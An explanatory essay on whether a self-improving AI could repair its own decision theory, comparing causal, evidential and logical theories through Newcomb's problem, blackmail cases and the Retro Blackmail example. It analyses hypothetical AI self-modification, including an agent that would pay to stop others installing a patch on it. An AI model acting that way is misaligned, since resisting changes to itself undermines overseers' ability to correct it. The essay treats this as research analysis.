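# Letting a self-improving AI work out decision theory for itself: early mistakes, flaws that persist and drifting goals

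## The proposal to leave decision theory to the AI

A decision theory is a rule that picks the option an agent should take, given what the agent believes and wants. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, and critics have found cases where each one leads an agent to do something that looks plainly foolish. This does little harm among people, since hardly anyone consults a formal rule before acting. An artificial agent might follow its rule consistently and at great scale, so the foolish cases deserve more attention. Its builders could try to find the right theory before switching the agent on, or they could give it an imperfect theory and let it find a better one as it improves itself.

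In a question on the forum LessWrong, Eli Tyre made the case for leaving decision theory to the AI. Tyre asked why the early Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had treated decision theory as an important part of building a "Friendly AI", meaning one whose effects would be good for people. The institute had imagined a "seed AI" that would rewrite itself repeatedly until it far surpassed its makers. Nobody expected every part of the seed AI to be good at first, since it would examine its own processes and replace the weak ones. Tyre questioned why decision theory should be an exception. The institute's researchers had worked out by reasoning that some decision theories leave an agent open to exploitation or unable to cooperate with others like it. A seed AI could presumably discover the same problem and fix it.

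Soares and Fallenstein (2014) defended MIRI's priorities in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They argued that a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe by deciding badly at a critical moment, and that testing alone would not rule this out. They cited a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. Run on real hardware, the algorithm instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. They argued that one needs to know why a decision procedure decides well to trust it in unforeseen situations. In their view, people who cannot state formally what the best decision is, even in theory, are probably not ready to build the shortcuts that approximate it in practice.

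This doesn't quite answer Tyre's question, which was about what a system would do after launch. Soares and Fallenstein were writing about what builders need to understand before they launch one. An AI might well repair a decision theory that its builders never understood. Whether it does so depends on what is wrong with the theories it might start from.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

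Most decision theories share a core. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that option:

EU(option) = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome, if the agent takes the option] × [utility of the outcome]

Suppose an agent values every dollar equally and can choose between $40 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The toss is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50 on average, so the agent chooses the toss.

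Almost all of the dispute between decision theories is about how to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, but to compare its options it has to work out what would happen if it took one of the others. It therefore needs a way to model a world in which it does something that it will not in fact do. Rival decision theories construct that model differently, though they nearly always agree about everyday choices.

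They lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record guessed what the player would do, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing. The player knows all of this. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times out of 100, whichever choice the player makes.

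*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about the outcome if you learned you had done it. An EDT agent therefore values each act by its expected payoff, conditional on doing it. Among players who take one box, 99 in 100 find the million, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Among players who take both, one in 100 finds it, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

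*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor acted yesterday, so nothing the player does now can change what is in the opaque box. If q is the probability that it contains the million, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for any q. The formal version of CDT uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent cuts every arrow leading into it, sets the act by hand, and follows the remaining arrows forward. No arrow runs from today's act to yesterday's prediction, so setting the act doesn't change the prediction. A CDT agent that knows itself well will take both boxes even though it will expect the opaque box to be empty.

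*Logical decision theory* (LDT) is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm is run or predicted. The family includes functional decision theory and the older timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2010. If the predictor made its guess by modelling how the player reasons, the same algorithm produces both the guess and the choice. An LDT agent therefore reasons that if its algorithm outputs "one box", the predictor's model will nearly always have output "one box" too. It calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box.

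EDT and LDT have looked alike so far, but they differ if the predictor ignores the player's reasoning and goes by a gene that most one-boxers happen to carry. As long as the player doesn't know whether it has the gene, one-boxing is still evidence that the opaque box is full, so the EDT agent takes one box. But the prediction no longer depends on the player's algorithm, so the LDT agent takes both boxes, as the CDT agent does.

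*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is a logical decision theory in which the agent picks the best overall policy, a plan that assigns an action to every possible observation, and follows it whatever it observes. In a second variation on the boxes, the big box is transparent too, and an infallible predictor fills it only if the player, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that sees the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. CDT and EDT agents both reason this way, since their choice no longer gives them any evidence about what is in the big box. The predictor therefore leaves their big box empty, and they get only $1,000. A UDT agent compares policies instead. Taking only the big box when it is full earns $1,000,000, while taking both when it is full earns at most $1,000, so the agent adopts the first policy and leaves the $1,000 behind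 even though it can see both amounts.

| | Predictor models the player's reasoning | Predictor goes by a gene | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes |
| EDT | one box | one box | both boxes |
| UDT | one box | both boxes | one box |

The UDT row in the table uses the logical version of UDT, in which only a real dependence on the algorithm counts. *Coherent Care*, an essay on LessWrong, describes another reading of UDT that just applies EDT's standard to whole policies instead of single acts. On that reading, a UDT agent might agree with EDT about the gene.

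### Why the theories remain in dispute

CDT is the leading decision theory among academics. Soares and Fallenstein reject it but call it the modern academic standard, and they say it is used under other names in statistics, economics and game theory, and implicitly in many narrow AI systems. Rob Bensinger of MIRI described it as the dominant theory among working decision theorists, in terminology notes reposted by Longterm Wiki. But academics do not all agree on it. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment grants that Newcomb cases support CDT, adds that the philosopher Arif Ahmed has described other cases that support EDT, and concludes that a new account is needed to get all of them right. Kment proposes judging an option by how probable it is that a good outcome follows in those possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything the decision does not causally affect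 stays as it actually is.

Defenders of CDT argue that the theory can be right even though its followers collect $1,000 and their rivals collect a million. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by a decision theorist who thinks the functional theory is wrong, starts from what it calls standard lore in the field, that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. For example, a person known to ignore threats receives fewer of them, but ignoring a threat may still be the wrong thing to do once it has arrived. On this view, the predictor pays people for having a certain disposition, which is no evidence that acting on it is rational. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a passage that *Coherent Care* quotes, makes the same argument about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both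 cooperate than if they both defect. One can hold that defecting is the right act and also that one should be the sort of person who cooperates.

Critics question the point of a theory of rational choice if agents do worse by following it. They also deny that such cases need a magical predictor. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its move 90 per cent of the time. Mutual cooperation gives each side 2 and mutual defection gives each side 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim nothing. If the programmers make the move they predict from the AI, cooperating brings it 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting brings 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A CDT agent still defects, because its move doesn't cause theirs. A *Newcomblike problem* is any situation like this, where something outside the agent depends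 on a prediction or copy of its decision. Software can be copied and its source code read, so an AI could face such problems far more often than a person does.

A player might try to avoid the puzzle by flipping a coin that no predictor can foresee, a possibility raised in a reader's comment on LessWrong's *Decision Theory FAQ*. The choice would then have no link to the prediction, and EDT and CDT would no longer disagree. The usual answer is to stipulate that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. An agent could also hope never to meet a good predictor, but that depends on its surroundings, and the theories still disagree about what it should do if it meets one.

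Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which EDT also does badly. An AI that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest, and who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the AI a letter asking for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent that receives the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, and it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. So it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. On average, an agent disposed to pay loses $100.2 million (0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150), while an agent disposed to refuse loses only the expected cost of the scandal,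 $0.6 million.

A CDT agent throws that letter away, but a different blackmailer can get money out of it. This blackmailer has a computer virus that will crash the market and cost the AI at least $150 million unless the AI wires $100 million within a day. The blackmailer stands to lose as much from a crash and is very averse to risk, and therefore releases the virus only if the AI is nearly certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so the CDT agent pays, as the blackmailer knew it would. The blackmailer would not have sent the demand to an agent that would refuse.

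LDT was designed with such cases in mind, and its main weakness is that it is unfinished. An agent that asks "what if my algorithm output something else?" is supposing something mathematically false, since a given program on a given input has only one output. Soares and Fallenstein conceded in 2014 that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to reason from such suppositions. UDT's refusal to revise its plan can also be a drawback. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it pays $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over $100 on tails, and on tails it asks for the $100. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. After tails, paying the $100 gains the agent nothing in the world it is actually in, but a UDT agent still pays. A timeless decision theorist would refuse. Bensinger gives that refusal as the reason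 the newer logical theories replaced the timeless one, though other people would consider it sensible.

If builders had to pick one of these theories today, they would therefore pick one that many informed people think is wrong. This is a large part of the appeal of leaving the choice to the AI.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Self-modification* means that an agent changes its own program. The change can be small, such as a faster search routine, or large, such as a new way of making decisions. An agent can also leave its own program alone, build a different system, and hand over its resources and tasks to that system. For the choice of a decision theory, the two routes are much the same, because in both an earlier agent settles how a later one will decide. The later agent is the *successor* in both cases.

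An agent can ask which decision theory should govern its choices from now on, but it has to answer using the theory it already has. That theory is *reflectively stable* if the agent would choose to keep it. If the agent would choose a different theory and is free to rewrite itself, it will abandon the one it has.

CDT fails this test in at least some circumstances. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that the predictor will examine its program on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday the prediction has not yet been made, and the agent's program will be one of its causes. By CDT's calculation, turning itself into a one-boxer before the examination is worth $990,000, against $11,000 for staying as it is. So the agent rewrites itself, though it would have taken both boxes if it had first learned of the game on Wednesday. The procedure that a CDT agent would choose for its successor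 is called Son-of-CDT, and it differs from LDT.

A decision theory can be reflectively stable and still be bad. An agent whose only rule was "never change this rule" would be perfectly stable but could be hopeless at everything else. Stability matters here because it affects predictions about the agent. If a theory is unstable, its flaws may be temporary, and the builders' analysis of the agent they launched may soon stop applying. Using a stable theory will not lead the agent to abandon it, so any flaws in the theory may persist.

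### The case for delegation

The argument for leaving decision theory to the AI starts from the observation that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision. Procedures can be ranked by their expected results, just as acts can. In 1986 the philosopher David Gauthier proposed that a disposition to decide in a certain way is rational if and only if its holder can expect at least as much utility from it as from any other disposition. An agent that can rewrite itself can compare keeping its present procedure with adopting another, as it would compare any other options. If it foresees that it will lose money to predictors or blackmailers under its present procedure, replacing the procedure has a higher expected utility than keeping it.

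The agent has reason to make that choice carefully because the stakes are unusually high. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that some changes an agent could make to itself would be ruinous, but a good one helps it reach its goals over its entire future, so a goal-seeking system has strong reasons to look for good changes and make them. The same reasoning applies to decision procedures. In the Monday example, the agent gains $979,000 from the switch in a single game. If it expects many such games, the gains would justify a great deal of research into decision theory before it commits to anything.

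The AI may also be better at decision theory than people are. Half a century after Nozick's paper, philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. A system that reasons better than they do might settle the question, or at least understand it better, and it could know more about the predictors and rivals it will actually meet. Its builders would only need to give it a starting theory good enough for it to recognize a better one.

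The proposal depends mostly on that condition. When an AI replaces a slow sorting routine, it judges the candidates by a standard independent of the old routine: whether they sort the list correctly and how long they take. A decision theory is harder to replace because the agent uses the old one to judge the candidates. If the old theory has a blind spot, the evaluation may have the same one. Tyre's seed AI could avoid this problem if it could step back from its current theory and do philosophy, weighing cases and principles as human researchers do. But an AI that is very good at reasoning with a decision theory might be poor at reasoning about one in this way, because the two are different activities.

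Whether delegation would work therefore depends on four questions. The first is what the agent would repair. It will change only what it sees as a defect, and an expected-utility maximizer may not see some apparent defects that way. One candidate is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dictates the choice. The second is what the agent could lose before it finishes, since improvement takes time and other agents may already be predicting it, making threats or striking bargains. The third is whether its goals would survive. Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals while improving how they pursue them, but an agent that rewrites itself many times has many chances to get that wrong. The fourth is whether something other than the agent's own theory could settle the matter, either the judgement of the people it works for or philosophical reasoning done well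 by the AI itself.

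## How an agent chooses the decision theory of its successor

In the Monday example, a CDT agent turned itself into a one-boxer because it expected to gain from it. The limits of such repairs are less obvious. Soares and Fallenstein examined them using a case with an agent, a copy of the agent, and two opportunities to rewrite, but no predictor.

### Rewriting before and after the copy

A CDT agent is going to play the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. The payoffs are the same as in the AI's game with its programmers: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 against 0 for a lone defector. Each player cares only about its own payoff. Events run in this order:

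1. At time 1, the agent may rewrite itself.
2. At time 2, someone copies the agent.
3. At time 3, each of the two resulting agents may rewrite itself.
4. At time 4, they play.

If the agent changes nothing at time 1, two CDT agents will meet at time 4, both will defect, and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will have the new program too, both will cooperate, and it will get 2. The copy's program is an effect of what the agent does now, so a CDT agent takes it into account and rewrites itself. (It would like even better to defect while the copy cooperates. But the two will be identical and in identical situations, so no instruction could make them act differently.)

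Now suppose the agent missed its chance at time 1. At time 3 the other player already exists, and nothing the agent does will affect it. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating has an expected utility of 2p, and defecting has an expected utility of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Rewriting itself to cooperate would lower the agent's expected utility by 1 whatever p is, so it leaves its program unchanged. The other player makes the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1.

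The calculation at time 3 is wrong because the agent treats p as a fixed number, when p is 1 if the agent decides to cooperate and 0 if it decides to defect. Both players run the same program on the same inputs, so if one decides to rewrite itself, the other does too. The calculation would be right for an outsider who could reprogram just one of the players after the copying and wanted to help it. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, that outsider should make the player defect.

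### The optimization target

The agent had the same preferences at time 1 and time 3, and it maximized expected utility both times. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a utility function and an instruction to maximize it do not determine which act is best. That also depends on how the agent works out what would happen if it acted otherwise. They call the utility function and this method together an *optimization target*.

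A CDT agent's target depends on the date. To evaluate an act, the agent holds fixed everything that the act doesn't affect, and as time passes there is more and more that it can no longer affect. At time 1 it could still affect the copy's program, and at time 3 it could not. So its target drifts even though its utility function stays the same. (A change in the utility function itself would be a separate problem.)

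At time 1 the agent can foresee the drift and has a reason to prevent it, since its later self will make a choice that yields 1 instead of 2. It would give up as much as 1 to bind itself. *Precommitment* means binding oneself now to a later choice that one would not otherwise make, and an agent with access to its own code can do this easily. Other methods are more expensive. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article that argues for LDT, describes a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem. The agent might pay an assistant $100, or even $100,000, to stand nearby and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. If it unexpectedly got the chance after the predictor had moved, it would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away.

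A defender of CDT can reply that this isn't really a change of mind. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, compares the agent with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to want something different once he heard the Sirens. But a CDT agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the prediction. It commits early because only an early commitment influences the predictor. Yudkowsky answers that this timing doesn't affect the payoff when the predictor is good, since agents who decide on the spot to take one box get the same money as those who commit to it early.

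EDT agents have a similar problem, though the successor they would choose changes as they learn things. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters secretly give half of their subjects a soda that makes people want chocolate ice cream, and the other half one that makes them want vanilla. Everyone who got the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In the past, nine in ten people who picked a flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking, an EDT agent values eating chocolate at $900,000 and eating vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. Before drinking, a binding promise to eat one flavour is no evidence about which soda the agent will get, so the agent values a promise to eat chocolate at $500,000 and a promise to eat vanilla at $501,000. It would therefore promise to eat vanilla, and an EDT agent that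 could edit its code would rewrite itself too.

### What a CDT agent installs

Suppose a CDT agent can replace itself at time t with any program it likes. It ranks the candidates by expected utility, counting only the causal effects of installing them at t. Each program is in effect a policy, since it fixes what the successor will do after every possible observation. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the agent will rewrite itself to choose forever after whatever would have been best by a causal counterfactual constructed at t. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, phrases the same rule as an instruction to the agent's later self to do what the agent would have precommitted to at time t. With this one rewrite, the agent doesn't need a separate patch for every Newcomblike problem it might meet.

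The successor does well in all Newcomblike problems that begin after t. It takes one box if the predictor examines it after t, and it refuses to pay the blackmailer with the computer virus if the blackmailer studies its program after t. It pays the $100 when the coin lands tails, as long as the predictor modelled a version of the agent from after t, because the arrangement was worth $4,950 when judged from t. Here it behaves like a UDT agent, and Soares and Fallenstein remark that choosing whole policies is essentially what CDT would prescribe to stop its own drift.

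The gains can be large when there are many copies. In Oesterheld's version of a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter, each of 20 players can either give every other player $2,000 or take $5,000 for itself. The players are a person and 19 exact copies, which a powerful being will make overnight. If everyone gives, each player gets $38,000, and if everyone takes, each gets $5,000. A follower of CDT who learns of the game the day before should find some way to become someone who gives before the copies are made, such as using the self-hypnosis manual that Oesterheld includes in the scenario. The next morning is too late, because each player regards the other 19 decisions as beyond its influence.

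None of this helps with predictions or copies made before t. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. It wants its successor to take one box if the predictor scanned the agent's program at 8 a.m., but both boxes if the scan was at 6 a.m. It makes this exception because the box that depends on the 6 a.m. scan is already full or empty by 7 a.m. By CDT's calculation, the exception earns the successor an extra $1,000 and changes nothing else. But a good predictor at 6 a.m. would have foreseen the rewrite, including the exception. If the predictor is right 99 times out of 100, successors with the exception will average $11,000 in such games, compared with $990,000 for successors without it.

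The successor likewise cooperates with a selfish clone made after 7 a.m. and defects against one made before, even if the earlier clone also gained the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and adopted the same program. Soares and Fallenstein based a blackmail example on this difference, in which the blackmailer has a copy of the agent's original code. Oesterheld notes that a CDT agent's precommitments also don't extend to cooperating with similar agents in distant parts of the universe, because those agents are not copies of any future version of it.

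Further rewriting does not change the date. Arbital's *Son of CDT* says the moment when the CDT agent wrote the successor's code has "magical significance" to the successor. Any agents the successor builds also treat that moment as special. This follows from how the successor was chosen, since it still evaluates everything from t, and from there an agent with a different date looks no better and may look worse.

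### How close the successor comes to LDT

One claim in Yudkowsky's paper sounds more optimistic. Yudkowsky argues that a CDT or EDT agent that must either stay as it is or modify itself to imitate a timeless decision-maker will choose imitation "on a large class of problems". The argument uses a case like the Monday example, in which a CDT agent adds a clause to its program telling it to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

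Yudkowsky has in mind problems where the payoff depends only on what sort of choice the agent makes in the decisions it faces. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor fills the box for anyone who will take only one box, however they arrive at that choice. Yudkowsky contrasts such problems with ones where the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already performed. In those, no rule does better than CDT, so a CDT agent has no reason to change.

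The apparent conflict with the limit that Soares and Fallenstein found comes from a difference in what the agent can choose between. Take a CDT agent that expects n games of Newcomb's problem with predictors who will examine it after t, and m games with predictors who examined it before t. By its own calculation, becoming an LDT agent gains it $979,000 in each of the n games and loses it $1,000 in each of the m games. If it can only stay as it is or become an LDT agent, it will become an LDT agent unless m is more than 979 times n. But an agent that writes its own code can also choose a hybrid that takes one box in the n games and both boxes in the m games. By the same calculation, the hybrid is worth $1,000 × m more than LDT, so the agent will prefer it if m is at least 1.

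Yudkowsky notes that a CDT agent might prefer some third algorithm to both its present one and the patched one. He also says that an agent using the timeless approach can do no better than a CDT agent that learns of Newcomb's problem in time to precommit, but does better whenever the CDT agent learns of it after the predictor has moved. The 2010 result therefore shows that CDT agents would move a long way towards LDT, but not that they would fully adopt it.

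### The dispute over Son-of-CDT

Arbital sums up Son-of-CDT as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". It presents this as what logical decision theorists think the rewrite generally produces, not as a theorem. Yudkowsky knew of no formal framework for computing the expected utility of whole decision algorithms, so he argued only from particular problems where the consequences of each algorithm can be worked out directly.

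Some people on LessWrong reject Arbital's description. They point out that a CDT agent doesn't value CDT for its own sake and will build whichever successor causes the most utility. Suppose the agent wants as many paperclips as possible and can hand over control to either the hybrid or a full LDT agent. The LDT agent would collect more money from predictors who acted before the handover, and could use it to make more paperclips, so these critics think the CDT agent should build the LDT agent.

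The CDT agent doesn't count the extra money an LDT successor would probably earn as an effect of building it, even though the agent doesn't value CDT for its own sake. The box is already full or empty, so the agent expects an LDT successor to leave $1,000 behind for nothing. The objection succeeds if building a successor makes the predictor predict again and refill the box. But then the prediction that matters comes after the handover, and the hybrid would take one box as well.

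A more serious worry is that no short description of Son-of-CDT will be right in general. Son-of-CDT is by definition whichever program has the best effects when the agent installs it, and which program that is depends on the agent's environment. If powerful agents punished programs of a certain kind, a CDT agent would avoid building one. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example. A superintelligence that can read an agent's thoughts offers it two boxes, and will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. An expected-utility maximizer that could modify its own code would make itself choose that way for the hour in question. Yudkowsky doesn't count this in favour of alphabetical order, but it does mean that Arbital's description holds only where others respond to what the agent does or would do, not to how it decides.

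Whether an agent replaces its decision theory also depends on its preferences. Yudkowsky imagines a CDT agent that values its way of reasoning above any sum of money. Such an agent would turn down the rewrite and keep two-boxing forever. Nobody is likely to build one on purpose, but the example shows that CDT's instability depends on the agent caring about outcomes rather than its own methods.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, objected to describing any agent as the "son of" another. Predicting what Son-of-X will do requires working out what X would build, which is probably much less well understood than X, and then how that thing would behave. Garrabrant also thought the idea poorly motivated, since someone with good reasons to favour the successor would presumably describe it directly instead of by reference to X. Paul Christiano replied that anyone who trusts X's decisions should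 also trust its choice of successor.

Garrabrant did find a use for the notion. A UDT agent is supposed to choose its policy without taking its observations into account, but it may still learn facts by calculation while choosing, such as the millionth digit of pi. Garrabrant suggested letting a version of the agent with very little computing power choose the program that a more powerful version will run. A limited agent does the same when it designs its own successor, so for an agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, the updateless version and the "son" would be the same thing. Wei Dai replied that it is hard to say how long the limited version should think. With too little time it may choose a terrible policy, and with too much it may learn facts that weaken its position in bargaining with other agents.

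### Decision rules that recommend themselves

Philosophers had asked a more general version of the question decades earlier. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) quotes Brian Skyrms, who wrote in 1982 about *self-recommending* decision rules. Being self-recommending is much like being reflectively stable, and Skyrms noted that a rule might have this property for some series of problems and not for others.

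Meacham makes this precise. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. A rule is self-recommending, for an agent with given beliefs and preferences, if the strategies that match how a follower of the rule would act are among those the rule ranks highest. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their preferences or lapse from the rule, since these problems aren't defects in the rule itself. For example, an alcoholic might rank "go to the bar and don't drink" above "stay home", and still be right to stay home because he expects that he would drink at the bar.

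EDT and CDT both fail the test even with these exclusions. EDT fails when both boxes are transparent, because an EDT agent would expect to do better by following a rule that leaves the $1,000 behind. CDT fails in an example from Meacham that involves no predictor or copy. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (half the apple, then a quarter, and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses Eden, which lowers her total by 10. Taking any one piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many others, so at each offer she does better by accepting. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she followed a rule of taking only the first 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple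 and stay in Eden.

Arbital considers this a strong reason to reject CDT. On the CDT view there are two subjects to study, rational decisions and the complicated "irrational" program that a rational agent would force its future self to run, while on the LDT view there is only one. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests keeping the two subjects separate and treating the desire to honour earlier plans as something like cooperation with one's past self.

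Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, argues that planning and acting can come apart without any irrationality. An agent controls only its present choice, and should treat its future choices as it would treat another person's. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better by both cooperating, but neither of them could bring that about alone. Schwarz discusses a case of Arif Ahmed's in which a nearly perfect predictor has put $100 in an opaque box only if it expected one-boxing. The other box is empty. The agent chooses its boxes and then bets on whether the prediction was right, at odds that make it sensible to back the predictor:

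| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, then back the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| Take both boxes, then bet against the predictor | $175 | −$25 |

The second plan pays $50 more than the first, whatever the predictor predicted. But on Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an agent that decides one step at a time should follow the first plan and can expect $125.

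This defence is less useful to an AI that can rewrite itself, since it controls its later choices and can choose a whole plan. Choosing a plan might still not benefit it. If the AI bound itself to the second plan, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen that, and the AI would lose $25. Control over its future choices helps a CDT agent only if it gets that control before the predictor acts.

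Another defence of the standard theories, which bears directly on self-modifying agents, comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. They suggested in 2004 that a bad result should not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle and rejects it because it answers a complaint about one situation by pointing to a different one. Some rules also avoid these results without binding. Meacham's own example, *cohesive decision theory*, tells an agent to always act as it would have bound itself to act at the start, given its initial beliefs and preferences. Because the beliefs an agent happened to have first seem arbitrary, Meacham prefers to use those it ought to have had before seeing any evidence. A CDT agent that rewrites itself can't choose its starting point in this way, because it has to start from the moment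 it first gained the ability to rewrite itself.

An AI with access to its own code can bind itself, so the Binding Principle would excuse most of the failures it would have under CDT. Meacham grants that EDT and CDT are both self-recommending among agents with this ability. A CDT agent in Eve's place would bind itself, before the first offer, to take a finite number of pieces. But Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acts before the agent is born. A CDT agent that can bind itself still takes both boxes there and gets only $1,000, and by its own calculation no other rule would have earned it more.

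## Flaws that survive self-improvement

A CDT agent that rewrites itself remains vulnerable to predictors who examined it before the rewrite, though it becomes safe from those who examine it afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this vulnerability can persist even after the earlier predictions run out, because anyone who holds a copy of the agent's original source code can start a new problem that the agent regards as having begun in its past. Their example is called Retro Blackmail.

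### Retro Blackmail

A wealthy AI is dealing with an honest researcher who has a copy of its original source code. The researcher also has a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million and shuts down only if the AI pays $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI has a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this, so must predict what an AI that started from the original code would do with that chance.

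The useful rewrite is a patch that makes the AI refuse all such demands. If the AI is the kind of program that accepts the patch, the researcher can tell this from the original code and never releases the virus, so the AI loses nothing. But a CDT agent turns the patch down. It reasons as follows:

1. The researcher's decision depends on what a copy of the AI, started from the original code, would do.
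2. Nothing the AI does now can change the original code. What the copy does is therefore a fixed fact, although the AI may not know it.
3. If the copy accepts the patch, the researcher will not release the virus, and the AI loses nothing whether or not it has accepted the patch itself.
4. If the copy declines the patch, the researcher will release the virus. The AI will then lose $100 million if it is free to pay, and $150 million if the patch stops it from paying.
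5. The patch therefore never helps and may cost $50 million, so the AI should decline it.

| | Copy accepts the patch | Copy declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| AI accepts the patch | loses nothing | loses $150 million |
| AI declines the patch | loses nothing | loses $100 million |

This is the argument for two-boxing again, and LDT's supporters would object to step 2. The copy runs the same code and faces the same choice, so it will make the same decision as the AI. Only the two cells where both accept or both decline can occur, and the AI does better if both accept.

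If the AI thinks the copy will decline with probability r, it calculates that accepting the patch costs it $50 million × r. Soares and Fallenstein note that the AI could consistently set r at 1, depending on how it draws its causal graph. After all, it is about to decline the patch itself. In that case it would pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the patch, then pay the researcher $100 million, and consider itself $1 million better off than if it had been patched.

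The AI would decline the patch even if it could apply it before the researcher obtained the code, because rewriting itself would not change the original version. A CDT agent sees a benefit in protecting itself against a blackmailer who will study its current program, but not against one who works from a backup.

### What the result assumes

Retro Blackmail needs some fairly specific conditions:

- The researcher predicts from the original code and ignores the AI's current program. If there is a probability y that the researcher will check the current program, the patch saves $100 million × y and costs at most $50 million × (1 − y). A CDT agent will therefore accept it if y is more than one third.
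- The AI is confident that it is not the copy. A researcher might make the prediction by running the original code in a simulation, and the simulated AI might be unable to tell that it was simulated. If the AI thinks it may be in that position, and cares about the real AI's money, accepting the patch could actually cause the researcher to hold back. The same threshold of one third applies. A researcher who analyses the code without running it would avoid this problem.
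- The researcher predicts well, and releases the virus only when confident of payment. Against someone who releases viruses regardless, the patch would just turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million.
- The AI cares only about the money. If it also hated giving in to threats, it might refuse without any patch.
- The builders did not install the refusal themselves before launch.

The researcher's accuracy is probably the hardest requirement to meet, since a person would have to predict a system that may be far more intelligent than they are, though another AI might manage it. Even if nobody ever carries out this exact scheme, it shows that a CDT agent can fully understand a weakness and still refuse a free repair.

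### What an EDT agent would repair

Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT "suffers from similar instability under self-modification, for similar reasons". Evidential Blackmail, their case of the letter about the scandal, illustrates this instability. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays $100 million because paying would be good news about the scandal.

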